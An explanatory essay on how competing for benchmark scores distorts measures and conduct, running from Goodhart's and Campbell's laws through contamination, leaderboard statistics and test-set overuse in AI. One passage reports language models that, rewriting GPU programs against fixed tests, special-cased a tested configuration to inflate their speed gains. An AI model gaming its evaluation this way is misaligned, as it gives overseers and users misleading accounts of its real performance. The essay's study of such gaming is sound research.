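# How competition on benchmarks distorts scores and conduct, from hospitals and car makers to AI developers

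## What a score measures and how competitors can raise it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare competitors. Examples include school exams, crash tests for cars, speed tests for processors and the question sets AI developers use to test their models. Published scores let outsiders compare things they could not easily judge for themselves. They also give competitors a target, and economists, psychologists and anthropologists have argued for about fifty years about the effects. Some hold that competing for a score makes it a less reliable measure. Others hold that competition drives real progress even when the score is a poor measure, or that the outcome depends on who sets the test, who sees it beforehand and what the winner gets.

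A school can illustrate most of the terms in that argument. Its goal is for pupils to be able to do mathematics. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so teachers use examination marks as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands for the goal. The examination paper and its marking scheme are the benchmark. If the school posts the pupils' names in order of marks, that list is a leaderboard. If it also gives a scholarship to the top pupil, it has created a tournament, a contest whose prizes depend on rank rather than absolute score. A pupil with 80 marks wins the scholarship if the best mark among the others is 79, but gets nothing if it is 81.

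The AI case has the same parts. Buyers want a model that can do programming work, developers report what share of a published set of programming tasks their models solved, and websites rank the models. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, assume that developers value first place not only overall but also within a class, such as models that anyone can download or models below a certain price. As an example, they cite OpenAI, which in August 2025 released downloadable models that were clearly weaker than its own best ones.

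Distortion is a change in conduct or scores that results from rewarding the proxy and moves the proxy away from the goal. Gaming is the narrower case in which a competitor raises its own score by means that do not advance the goal to the same degree. A competitor can game a measure without breaking any rule.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The best-known statement of the problem began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks adopted targets for the money supply to control inflation. Economists measure the money supply in several ways, and each country chose the measure that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had targeted.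 At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he offered, half as a joke, the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularity Goodhart had in mind may be real rather than a fluke, yet still depend on the institutions that were in place when statisticians collected the data. When the authorities change how they exert control, the people they control have a reason to act differently. Economists know this part of the idea as the Lucas critique. Goodhart adds that the authorities change too. Once they have announced a target, they want to show that they met it, and they may ignore manipulation they notice. He describes his evidence as limited observation with no deeper analysis behind it. Luck could also explain part of what he saw. If each bank picked whichever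 quantity had the best record, some of those records were probably good by chance and would have worsened even without pressure from anyone.

Much later, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, modeled a case where people do game the measure. A statistician, say at a consumer bank, fits a formula to honest past data and publishes it. Future applicants can then inflate whatever the formula counts, at a cost to themselves. Suppose one item has weight β, and inflating it by x costs an applicant cx²/2. The applicant gains βx in predicted score, so they do best by inflating the item by x = β/c, which makes the prediction too high by β²/c. Doubling an item's weight therefore quadruples the error. But every applicant in this version faces the same costs and inflates by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same even if the scores rise well above the truth. The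 bank can correct its predictions by subtracting a constant, which leaves the applicants with nothing to show for their expense. If the cost depends instead on the size of the lie relative to the true value, applicants with more of an item inflate it by more, and the bank has to lower the weights themselves.

Campbell's law comes from the evaluation of government programmes. The American psychologist Donald Campbell set it out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976; reprinted as Campbell, 2011). The more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, he argued, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more likely its use is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He gave the example of Chicago, where people trusted census figures more than vote counts, even though voting was protected by far more elaborate precautions.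 Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while census figures had decided very little.

Campbell's police example shows why he needed a law about the process as well as one about the indicator. Some American police departments were judged by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving the crime, which made the statistic misleading. But burglars caught in the act could also get lighter sentences by confessing to many old burglaries, including some that the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed they had never committed. This distorted justice as well as the statistic. Using a verifiable number does not prevent such harm. During the Vietnam War, the US military replaced its implausible estimates of enemy casualties with a count of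 bodies left on the battlefield, a deliberately conservative figure. Commanders then came under pressure to produce bodies, and Campbell traces the massacre of villagers at My Lai to that pressure. He took such cases seriously but admitted that they were mostly anecdotes.

Most people now quote a shorter version, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about the auditing of British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Parker's glossary entry, *Goodhart's Law*, connects her sentence with examination performance. Hoskin had used nearly the same words before Strathern, in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), and had already attached Goodhart's name to them.

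These are different claims, though writers often treat them as one. Goodhart described a relationship between two quantities, and his claim doesn't require anyone to cheat or even compete. Campbell described people under pressure, and his law covers harm to the work that can occur while the numbers stay accurate. Strathern's sentence leaves out the mechanism and is the most absolute of the three. A single target that remained a good measure would refute it, but would not refute Goodhart, who described a tendency, or Campbell, who described a matter of degree. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes how far later readers have stretched Goodhart's wording. Machine learning researchers have since tried to restore some precision. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi) describes attempts to distinguish cases where optimising a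 proxy serves the goal from cases where it does harm.

### Five ways to improve a score or a rank

Everyone hopes competitors will raise their scores through real improvement, as when a pupil learns more mathematics and gets a higher mark. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators as long as teachers kept aiming at general competence.

Competitors can also shift their effort towards whatever the score counts. When an American employment office rated its staff by the number of cases they handled, the staff held quick, useless interviews. When it rated them by the number of people they placed in jobs, they concentrated on the easiest clients and neglected those who most needed help. Soviet factories made the largest nails they could when their targets were set in tonnes, and the smallest when the targets were set in units. Nobody in these examples broke a rule. Economists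 study the problem with the multitask model, in which a worker divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

Selective disclosure means testing several versions, or testing on several benchmarks, and publishing only the favourable results. Every published number may be true, and there is often no rule against it. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the 231 benchmarks that 11 AI developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in the announcement of only one model. Developers reported their own results on 36 benchmarks that they had wholly or partly created. This leaves them plenty of room to choose favourable benchmarks, though it does not prove that anyone hid a bad score, since a new kind of product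 may need a new kind of test. Readers comparing two models will often find no benchmark on which both developers published a score. Developers can also test several variants of a model in private and release only the best.

Falsification makes the reported number wrong, and almost by definition breaks the rules. Campbell gives the example of President Nixon's campaign against crime. He judged that its main effect was on the crime statistics, because police forces left offences unrecorded or moved them into less serious categories.

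Some ways of raising a score are hard to classify. In an experiment in Texarkana in the early 1970s, private contractors taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to how much each child's test score rose. An outside evaluator discovered that they were teaching the answers to questions from the final test. The contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, and they had delivered it. Most people considered this a scandal, but they still debated whether a contractor could fairly drill children on similar questions from other tests. Both practices are possible in AI development. A benchmark's own questions can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, or a developer can train the model on other questions of the same kind. Contamination can happen by accident, because developers gather training data from the internet in bulk.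 Most people would consider deliberate contamination cheating, while training on similar questions is ordinary practice and an extreme form of shifted effort.

A competitor can also move up a ranking by making rivals do worse. A pupil who hides the library's only copy of the textbook doesn't earn more marks but may move up a place in the class. Economists call this sabotage, a deliberate act that takes effort or other resources and lowers a rival's performance or chance of winning. Most contests forbid it. Sabotage makes sense only where rank matters, and in theory it increases with the gap between what the winner and the loser receive. It differs from gaming because the saboteur's own score is still accurate.

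### How AI models get their scores

The simplest method is a fixed test set. The tester gives every model the same questions, compares the answers with a key and reports the percentage correct. A well-known example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 that covers subjects from physics to law. Its successor, MMLU-Pro, added six wrong but plausible options to the original four, so random guessing now scores 10% on average instead of 25%. The percentage therefore depends on how the test is built as well as on the model's ability. It also depends on the choice of subjects. GPQA Diamond, which Baack and colleagues class as a test of general knowledge, consists of chemistry (47%), physics (43%) and biology (10%). Most popular test sets are also static, with public questions that never change, so the questions can end up in training data over time.

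Agent tasks use a program instead of an answer key to score the model. An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools, such as opening files, editing them and running code. In SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known sets, the agent receives the code of a real software project and a description of a fault. It changes the code, and a program then runs the project's tests. The score is the percentage of tasks solved, and any change that passes the tests counts as a solution, even if it does not properly fix the fault. Baack and colleagues found that developers highlighted agent tasks more and more during 2025, and older categories such as mathematics and coding less.

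The remaining method relies on people's preferences. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user types a request, sees the replies of two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If model A has the rating a and model B the rating b, then

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Only the difference between the ratings affects the result, so adding the same amount to every model's rating changes nothing. A computer searches for the ratings that would have made the votes most probable, and the site ranks the models by rating. The formula assumes that each model's quality is the same for every voter, so if programmers and poets want different things, the rating blends their preferences.

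Hays and colleagues report that in the spring of 2026 the model in first place won 58% of its votes against the model in 20th place. The formula gives a − b = ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. If that gap is spread evenly over the 19 steps between them, each step is 0.017, and a model would beat the one just below it 50.4% of the time. It would take about 14,000 direct votes between the two for this edge to equal one standard error, the usual measure of chance variation. Pairs of models on Arena typically have tens to hundreds. Each model also has thousands or tens of thousands of votes against other models, which add information, but the order of close neighbours still depends a good deal on chance.

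### Who acts on the scores

Hays and colleagues say that consumers, investors and technology companies all treat Arena's rankings as a credible signal of quality, and cite examples from 2024 and 2025. They add that organisations can use such comparisons to decide what to buy, and researchers to decide which techniques to pursue. Their model takes the value of first place as given, so how much a high rank is worth remains unclear. Their list does not include governments, which set most of the targets in Campbell's cases.

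The press and the wider public now get benchmark scores mainly from developers' own announcements. Of the 139 releases that Baack and colleagues examined, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark. Baack and colleagues also cite research on journalism which found that coverage of AI tends to follow industry sources and often takes companies' claims at face value. Developers seem willing to keep using benchmarks with known faults. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, had official answers that published research directly contradicted. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark in release announcements came after the report. The benchmark was new that year and its use was growing anyway, so the criticism may have slowed its spread a little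 without stopping it.

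## The view that competing for a score spoils it

Pessimists about measurement think that even a good score will become misleading once people have enough reason to chase it. The idea is older than Campbell's law. In 1862 Robert Lowe, the politician who oversaw British education, proposed to pay schools by results. An inspector would test every pupil in English and arithmetic once a year, and the school would lose a small sum for each one who failed or was absent. The critic Matthew Arnold, who was also a school inspector, replied that children learn to read intelligently from a broad education, not from reading drill. He kept meeting pupils who had memorised a great many facts but could not follow a serious piece of prose. But he had also complained of cramming before the reform, so the payments cannot explain everything he saw.

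### Paying for the wrong thing

In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, which updates a 1975 essay, the management scholar Kerr (1995) starts by observing that people find out what is rewarded and then do it, or pretend to, often to the exclusion of everything else. One of his cases is an American insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. New clerks soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!", because customers usually complained only when they received too little.

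The company's pay rises worked no better. An outstanding clerk got 5%, an ordinary one 4%, and one whose negligence might have got them fired elsewhere 3%. A clerk lost the whole rise after a third absence or late arrival within six months, so the company got attendance instead of the performance it hoped for. Competition for a score distorts little if the prize is trivial. Clerks had to compete for the 5% rise, since no more than two in a section could earn it, but many ignored the contest because winning was worth only one percentage point.

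Kerr cites Broward County, Florida, which paid psychiatrists to assess whether elderly or disabled people could manage their own affairs. A psychiatrist earned $325 for finding the person incompetent and $125 for finding them competent. Of the 598 cases that the county opened and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a ruling of incapacity. Kerr has no comparison with a county that paid the same fee for either finding, and perhaps only clear cases reached a hearing, so we can't tell how much the fee affected the rulings.

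Kerr blames managers' fascination with objective criteria and their habit of rewarding whatever is easiest to see. He adds that some organisations secretly want the conduct they complain about, and that others put fairness ahead of results. He is less pessimistic than Campbell because he sees the folly as a mistake, which a manager can correct after finding out what the firm really rewards. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, doubt that it is always a mistake. They argue that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once and may sensibly reward one while hoping for the other. Kerr would answer that an employer who gets good work without rewarding it is only a "fortunate bystander". On both views, some people do unrewarded work for reasons of their own. The pessimists' case depends largely on what happens to that work when a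 reward for something else is introduced.

### How a reward moves effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built the standard model of this problem. They began with a dispute over whether to pay American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing and to drill the basic skills tested.

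Suppose a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which the test measures, and t₂ into higher-order thinking, which it does not. The effort costs the teacher C(t₁, t₂), and each extra unit costs more than the last. The school pays a fixed wage plus a commission r for each point of measured performance. The teacher adds effort on basic skills until one more unit would cost them r. Teaching higher-order thinking earns no commission, so they do only as much of it as they would for their own satisfaction.

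Now the school raises r, and the teacher does more on basic skills. If that leaves them more tired or shorter of time for the other task, the two kinds of effort are substitutes and t₂ falls. If preparing one kind of lesson makes the other easier, they are complements and t₂ rises. When the test measures basic skills without error, the best commission for the school is

r = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

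Here B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of each kind of effort is worth to the school. C₁₂ is how much harder an extra unit of one kind makes the next unit of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly higher-order teaching gets harder as the teacher does more of it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of higher-order teaching the teacher drops for each unit of basic teaching they add. The school should base the commission on the value of the measured work minus the value of the teaching it displaces. If the displaced teaching is worth more, the school does best with no commission, even though its test is perfectly accurate. If the two kinds of teaching are complements, the ratio is negative, and the school should pay more than the measured work alone would justify.

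In a more extreme version, the worker has a single pool of attention and can move it freely between tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply it to a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure punctuality but not courtesy, care over details or helpful advice. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, draws all the builder's attention to speed, so the best contract pays a fixed price. This result holds only if the builder likes the work enough to do some of it without a bonus, and if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part.

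Some business practices fit the model. Bonuses for finishing on time are rare in home renovation but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that homeowners also often change their plans, which would make a deadline hard to enforce. Fast-food chains typically give the managers of their own outlets no bonus for sales or profit, while people who buy a franchise keep at least 90% of their sales. Franchisees also own the outlet's future value, so they have a reason to look after it. These patterns suggest that firms avoid strong incentives where they can't measure everything that matters, but they don't show directly that such incentives would do harm.

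### When gaming displaces real work

Teaching basic skills has some value, but gaming a score may have none. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cover this case, using the example of an agent who manipulates accounting figures. A small calculation shows when gaming only inflates a score and when it ruins the work.

Let a competitor's score be q + kg, where q is real quality, g is gaming, and k is the number of points that each unit of gaming adds. Each point earns b. If real work and gaming have separate costs, q²/2 and g²/2, the competitor maximises

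b(q + kg) − q²/2 − g²/2

The competitor's best choices are q = b and g = bk. With b = 2 and k = 0.5, the competitor chooses q = 2 and g = 1, which gives a real quality of 2 and a score of 2.5. If b doubles to 4, quality rises to 4 and the score to 5, so the gap grows from 0.5 to 1. In this example, higher stakes produce both better work and a more inflated score.

The result changes if both activities draw on one budget of time and staff, with a cost of (q + g)²/2. A unit of effort then earns b in real work and bk in gaming, so the competitor puts everything into whichever earns more. With k = 0.5, they don't game at all, and both quality and score are 2. With k = 1.5, they choose q = 0 and g = 3, for a score of 4.5. An outsider who compared that with the score of 2.5 in the first case would pick the product with zero quality.

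This competitor would also have done nothing without a reward, so the reward has not yet displaced any real work. Suppose instead that they enjoy the first unit of work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume of the builder, and that the cost is (q + g − 1)²/2. Without a reward they are content to do one unit of real work. With b = 2 and k = 1.5 they do no real work, spend four units on gaming and score 6. Opponents of test-based pay for teachers feared this outcome. Whether higher stakes help or harm therefore depends less on their size than on whether gaming takes time and money away from real work.

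Equal gaming leaves the ranking intact, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's simplest case, but gaming can reverse the ranking when competitors differ. Suppose the first competitor, with a score of 2.5, faces a rival who finds real work twice as costly and gaming more productive, with k = 1.5 and separate costs. The rival chooses q = 1 and g = 3 and scores 5.5, so the competitor who is weaker at real work wins.

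### What rivalry adds

The discussion so far has assumed that each competitor responds only to the reward for each point. Pessimists argue that rivalry makes things worse because anyone who refuses to game the score falls behind those who do. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, give the example of an honest American teacher who risks dismissal because pupils arrive with inflated marks that fall back to normal in the teacher's class.

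They think AI is especially exposed. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers to make a measure of error as small as possible, so the measure is by definition the target. They cite essay-grading software that gives good marks to computer-generated gibberish with sophisticated vocabulary. But the error that training reduces is usually the error on the training data, and a developer can lower it without having seen the benchmark. Benchmark scores become targets mainly when developers choose data, methods and versions because they raise the score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, describe this happening on Chatbot Arena, where they found that some large developers disclosed results selectively. They warn that reliance on one leaderboard may lead companies to fit their models to it without advancing the technology.

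The pressure can affect even people who disapprove of gaming benchmarks. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe a family of French-English language models that they trained at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. They chose not to find and remove benchmark questions from their training data, because they did not see how it was in their interest when they would be comparing their models with others whose developers had made no great effort to do the same.

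They also wrote down a formal version of the problem. Each developer chooses a level of contamination c between 0 and 1, and receives

u = m(c − c̄) − αc − βp(c) − γ

The average level among the other developers is c̄, and m is the value of the advantage in reported scores from contaminating more than they do. Contamination also makes the model somewhat worse at other things, which lowers the developer's payoff by α per unit. The chance of detection, p(c), rises from 0 for a clean model to 1 for one trained only on benchmark data, and detection brings a penalty β. The last term, γ, is a fixed loss that applies only if c is above zero.

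No developer contaminates if m ≤ α, because each unit of contamination then costs at least as much as it gains, whatever the risk of detection. If m > α, a developer looks for the level c* at which the extra expected penalty from a little more contamination equals the extra gain, or βp′(c*) = m − α. All developers contaminate to this level if the total gain after the expected penalty, (m − α)c* − βp(c*), covers the fixed cost γ, and otherwise none do.

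For example, if m = 2, α = 1, β = 1 and p(c) = c², then c* is 0.5 and the gain is 0.25. With a fixed cost of 0.1, everyone contaminates. All inflate their scores equally, so no one gets ahead, but all bear the costs and end up with −0.85. If all abstained, each would get zero, but a lone abstainer would get −1, which is worse than contaminating. Tripling the penalty reduces the gain to about 0.083, below the fixed cost, and contamination stops. Raising the fixed cost to 0.3 also stops it.

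The game supports part of the pessimists' claim about rivalry. Competition turns contamination into pure waste, because the advantages cancel out and the harms remain. But c̄ drops out of each developer's decision, so a developer would contaminate as much among honest rivals as among cheats. In the model, then, one developer's gaming doesn't provoke another's. The model also doesn't capture the reasoning that Godey and colleagues give for leaving their own data alone, which depended on what others had done. Rivals' choices would matter only if the prize depended on rank or the penalty shrank when everyone was guilty.

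Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, model a contest in which rivals divide their effort between creative work, which is more productive for abler contestants, and mechanical work, such as trying out many settings of a program, which raises anyone's score. They count as manipulation only the extra mechanical work that competition causes, compared with what a contestant would choose to do alone. In their model, less able contestants do this extra work and the most able do not. Giving more of the prize money to the top places reduces it, because everyone then has more reason to be creative, so steeper rewards need not make gaming worse.

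They tested their model on nearly 1,500 programs from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, and used a language model to count the creative and mechanical techniques in each. The more able contestants put in roughly 50% more creative effort and about the same mechanical effort, and scored around 4% higher, so scores still distinguished them from weaker contestants. But all the programs came from contests, so they don't show how the same people would have worked without rivals. The programs also date from before ChatGPT, and in the researchers' model, sufficiently capable AI makes mechanical work so productive that scores no longer reflect ability at all.

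### What the argument needs

The pessimists' conclusion follows only if gaming is easy, hard to detect and rewarded. The Gaperon project provides some evidence on each of these conditions for AI benchmarks.

Godey and colleagues deliberately contaminated one of their models by continuing its training on a mixture that included the benchmarks' own test questions. Its scores became competitive with those of similar models, and its writing got only moderately worse. But even when test questions made up 75% of the mixture, the model only modestly outperformed comparable open models.

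Contamination can happen by accident, and avoiding it takes work. The automatic filters developers use to select high-quality web text can even make it worse. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions among almost 100,000 web documents and ran four such filters on them. One filter, which had helped to select the training data for the open model OLMo 2, ranked every hidden question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in its top 5%. Keeping only that top 5% would make those questions about 20 times as common in the training data. Godey and colleagues found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in OLMo 2's data, compared with 1% for its predecessor, although some matches were stock phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?" Their game assigns an entry cost to contamination and none to training a clean model. For many developers the reverse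 is probably true, which makes the game too optimistic.

Contamination is difficult to detect. Anyone can search OLMo 2's training data because its makers published it, but outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models. Godey and colleagues know of no method that identifies a mildly contaminated model with great confidence.

Rewards are where there is least evidence. Godey and colleagues think the field values a lead on well-known benchmarks more than good writing, which would make m larger than α, but they measured neither quantity. One of their own models, trained on text they selected for linguistic quality, tended to beat its counterparts when a language model judged their writing, yet it lagged behind most models of its size on benchmarks. The developer of such a model has a good deal to gain from gaming benchmarks if customers choose from a table of scores, but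 nothing to gain if they choose by reading the output.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy, a fixed wage, suits an employer who controls the pay. It is harder to apply to AI developers, because their reward comes from many customers and investors, none of whom can reduce it alone. Thomas and Uminsky want evaluators to combine several measures with qualitative accounts and the views of the people a system affects. They quote the argument that gaming several measures at once is much harder than gaming one, and the example of the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses. In the worked example, using several measures would lower k, the points each unit of gaming adds.

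Some rewards need no proxy. Kerr mentions a neighbour's boy who gets five dollars for cutting the lawn, but only after the owner inspects it. The owner can see the whole lawn, so the boy has little to gain from anything except cutting the grass.

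## The view that imperfect scores still drive real progress

Optimists about benchmarks concede many of the pessimists' points, but they point out that research in several fields sped up once people began competing for a published score, and that the results proved useful outside the contest. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites the 2024 Nobel Prize for John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, whose program for predicting protein structures came out of benchmark-driven research.

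### The common task method

A few researchers shared test data in the late 1950s, but the practice took hold in speech recognition in the 1980s. American funders had grown wary of AI research, which often promised more than it delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a government standards institute prepare shared recordings, and judged his programme by how well its systems recognised the speech in them. TIMIT, one of the first collections, contained ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, divided in advance into training and test sets. Researchers call this combination of shared data, a fixed measure of success and open competition the common task method. The linguist Mark Liberman traces it to a credibility crisis in language technology, according to the course notes *Pre-read*.

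*Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, quotes the researcher Kenneth Church on why the project worked. Funding could start because it was "glamour-and-deceit-proof", and continue because funders could measure progress. Researchers who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Church valued this because they could try a small change, learn at once whether it helped, and build on it, though a pessimist might see the hourly testing as fixation on a number.

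In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho argues that a field advances fastest when its researchers compete on a defined task and share their data and code. He calls this frictionless reproducibility, because anyone can rerun a rival's experiment within minutes and start improving on it. When entrants keep their code secret, other researchers can't see how the winner won, so they can't tell whether the method was just a set of random tweaks that got lucky.

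Donoho offers this as his opinion after almost 50 years of working with data, and other things changed over the same period. He estimates that the world's computing capacity has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began, and companies have spent billions on AI researchers and machines. His examples also suggest that a field can progress without shared code. DARPA's contests in face and fingerprint recognition let entrants keep their methods secret, yet he counts both among the fields where contests brought programs to human level.

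The Netflix Prize shows how a contest can reveal the value of an old idea. From 2006 to 2009, Netflix offered $1 million for better predictions of its customers' film ratings. A pseudonymous entrant did well with matrix factorisation, and the leaderboard made clear that it beat the usual method of looking for similar viewers or films. Matrix factorisation describes each film and each viewer by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Researchers had proposed it for film recommendations by 1998, but *Datasets* explains that its advantage was not yet apparent.

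Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes a more guarded case in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay about his book. He lists the charges against benchmarks, including gaming and narrow research, and accepts them all. In his view, benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did", and researchers still have to explain why. He still thinks today's language-model benchmarks set bad incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models a contest in which some developer can generally gain by changing how much it trains for the benchmark, so the competition never settles.

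### Rankings and scores

Part of Hardt's explanation is that a ranking can be right when every score is wrong. Equal inflation cancels out, as in Hennessy and Goodhart's simplest case, and a little unequal inflation does no harm either. Let q₁ and q₂ be the real quality of two competitors, the first of them better, and let b₁ and b₂ be the inflation in their scores. The ranking is correct as long as

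b₂ − b₁ < q₁ − q₂

Suppose two models would solve 70% and 68% of fresh problems. If preparing for the benchmark adds 10 points to the first and 11 to the second, they score 80 and 79, and the better model still leads. If it adds 13 to the second instead, the second leads 81 to 80. The real gap near the top of a leaderboard is often small, so a slight difference in inflation can reverse the ranking.

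The best evidence comes from ImageNet, a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. When researchers tested the same programs on newly collected photographs, all of them scored lower, but their ranking stayed largely the same. Other researchers built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web data meant to resemble ImageNet only in size. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch and got the same ranking. Hardt concludes that other people can rely on a benchmark's rankings rather than its scores.

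But rankings don't always carry over from one benchmark to another. In the 1990s support vector machines, a rival technique, were competitive with neural networks on the standard test of handwritten digits, which was one reason researchers lost interest in neural networks. *Datasets* notes that the field was late to recognise how clearly neural networks won on newer benchmarks such as ImageNet. A ranking also can't show whether the best model is good enough. For example, a hospital that needs a program to miss fewer than 1% of tumours has to know the program's score.

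Many language-model leaderboards combine several tasks into one ranking, which makes the order less stable. Suppose a website ranks models by their average place on three tasks. Model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on the third, so A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Then two weaker models enter. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, where A drops to fourth place. A's average is now 2 and B's is still 1.67, so B leads although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top contenders.

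### How long a test set lasts

A test set is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, so every score contains some luck. A researcher who tries many versions of a program and keeps the one with the best score is partly selecting for luck. Textbooks therefore advise leaving the test data untouched until the end. Most researchers ignore this advice, and people often run tens of thousands of evaluations on a popular test set.

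Statisticians can put a limit on the damage. Suppose someone fixes k models in advance and tests them all on n questions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result: the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Setting that chance to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 models, 10,000 questions and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.023, so we can be 95% sure that all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 percentage points of what the models would get on an endless supply of such questions. This margin grows slowly, from 1.4 points for one model to 3.0 for a million, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of models.

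This guarantee fails if people use earlier scores to design new models. The worst error then grows roughly as √(k/n), which for the same numbers is 0.32, or 32 points. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook by Hardt and Benjamin Recht, describes a way to produce such errors on a test of yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. An entrant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses, keeps the 500 or so that score above 50%, and answers each question by a majority vote among them. Each list kept matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final entry will score about 57%, though it would get 50% on new questions. This 7-point error is smaller than 32 points because √(k/n) leaves out a constant factor, but it is three times the limit for models fixed in advance.

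Real contests look more like the case of models fixed in advance. The evidence includes the ImageNet result and a study of more than 100 Kaggle contests, in which Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) found little sign that entrants had fitted their programs to the quirks of the test set. One likely reason is that researchers build their models in similar ways. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Similar models are lucky on the same images, so testing 1,000 of them inflates the best score less than testing 1,000 unrelated ones. It probably also helps that researchers tend to publish only clear improvements on the previous best, and so ignore many small fluctuations.

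Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm turns this habit into a rule. The organiser scores each entry privately and publishes the new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old score. With a margin of one point, an entrant can see at most about 100 new scores, however many entries they submit. The vote among random guesses no longer achieves much, because the entrant learns almost nothing from most of the lists.

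The error of the best score so far is guaranteed to be at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). For k = 1,000 entries and n = 10,000 questions, that is about 12 points, again leaving out a constant factor. With 10,000 entries it is still about 12 points, while √(k/n) rises to 100. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later improved the guarantee by adding randomness.

Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. Because there was little overfitting to correct, the replay shows only that the rule is harmless. When they compared the top entry with the next nine on separate data, only two differed significantly from it. Much of the order at the top was due to chance, even without gaming.

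Repeated testing does more harm when a program can recognise the test. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three language models rewrite programs for graphics chips, keeping each new version only if it scored better on a fixed set of test configurations. Of 53 gains of at least 5%, 16 did not carry over to a configuration not used in the search. One program checked for a tested case and ran a special routine for it, which made it eight times as fast as the original on that case but about 10% slower on the new configuration. Nobody had asked the models to game the test. Still, 37 of the gains carried over, and two of the failures occurred only because the hardware had no speed left to gain.

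### Buyers who try the product

Optimists expect people who use AI models or build on published methods to notice when a high score doesn't reflect real quality, much as the lawn owner in Kerr's example looked at the grass before paying. People seem to assume this more often than they study it. An anonymous reader in an online discussion of Hardt's book argues that a method that merely scores well tends not to survive, because other researchers try it, find that it fails on newer benchmarks and drop it.

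For a company, the argument depends on repeat business. Suppose a model costs $20 a month and an inflated score attracts 1,000 customers who all leave after a month. The developer earns $20,000. A good model that keeps 200 customers for two years earns $96,000. A developer who can only do one will build the good model, but one who can afford both will also inflate the score and earn $116,000. The risk of losing disappointed customers is therefore a stronger incentive to do real work than to keep the score accurate.

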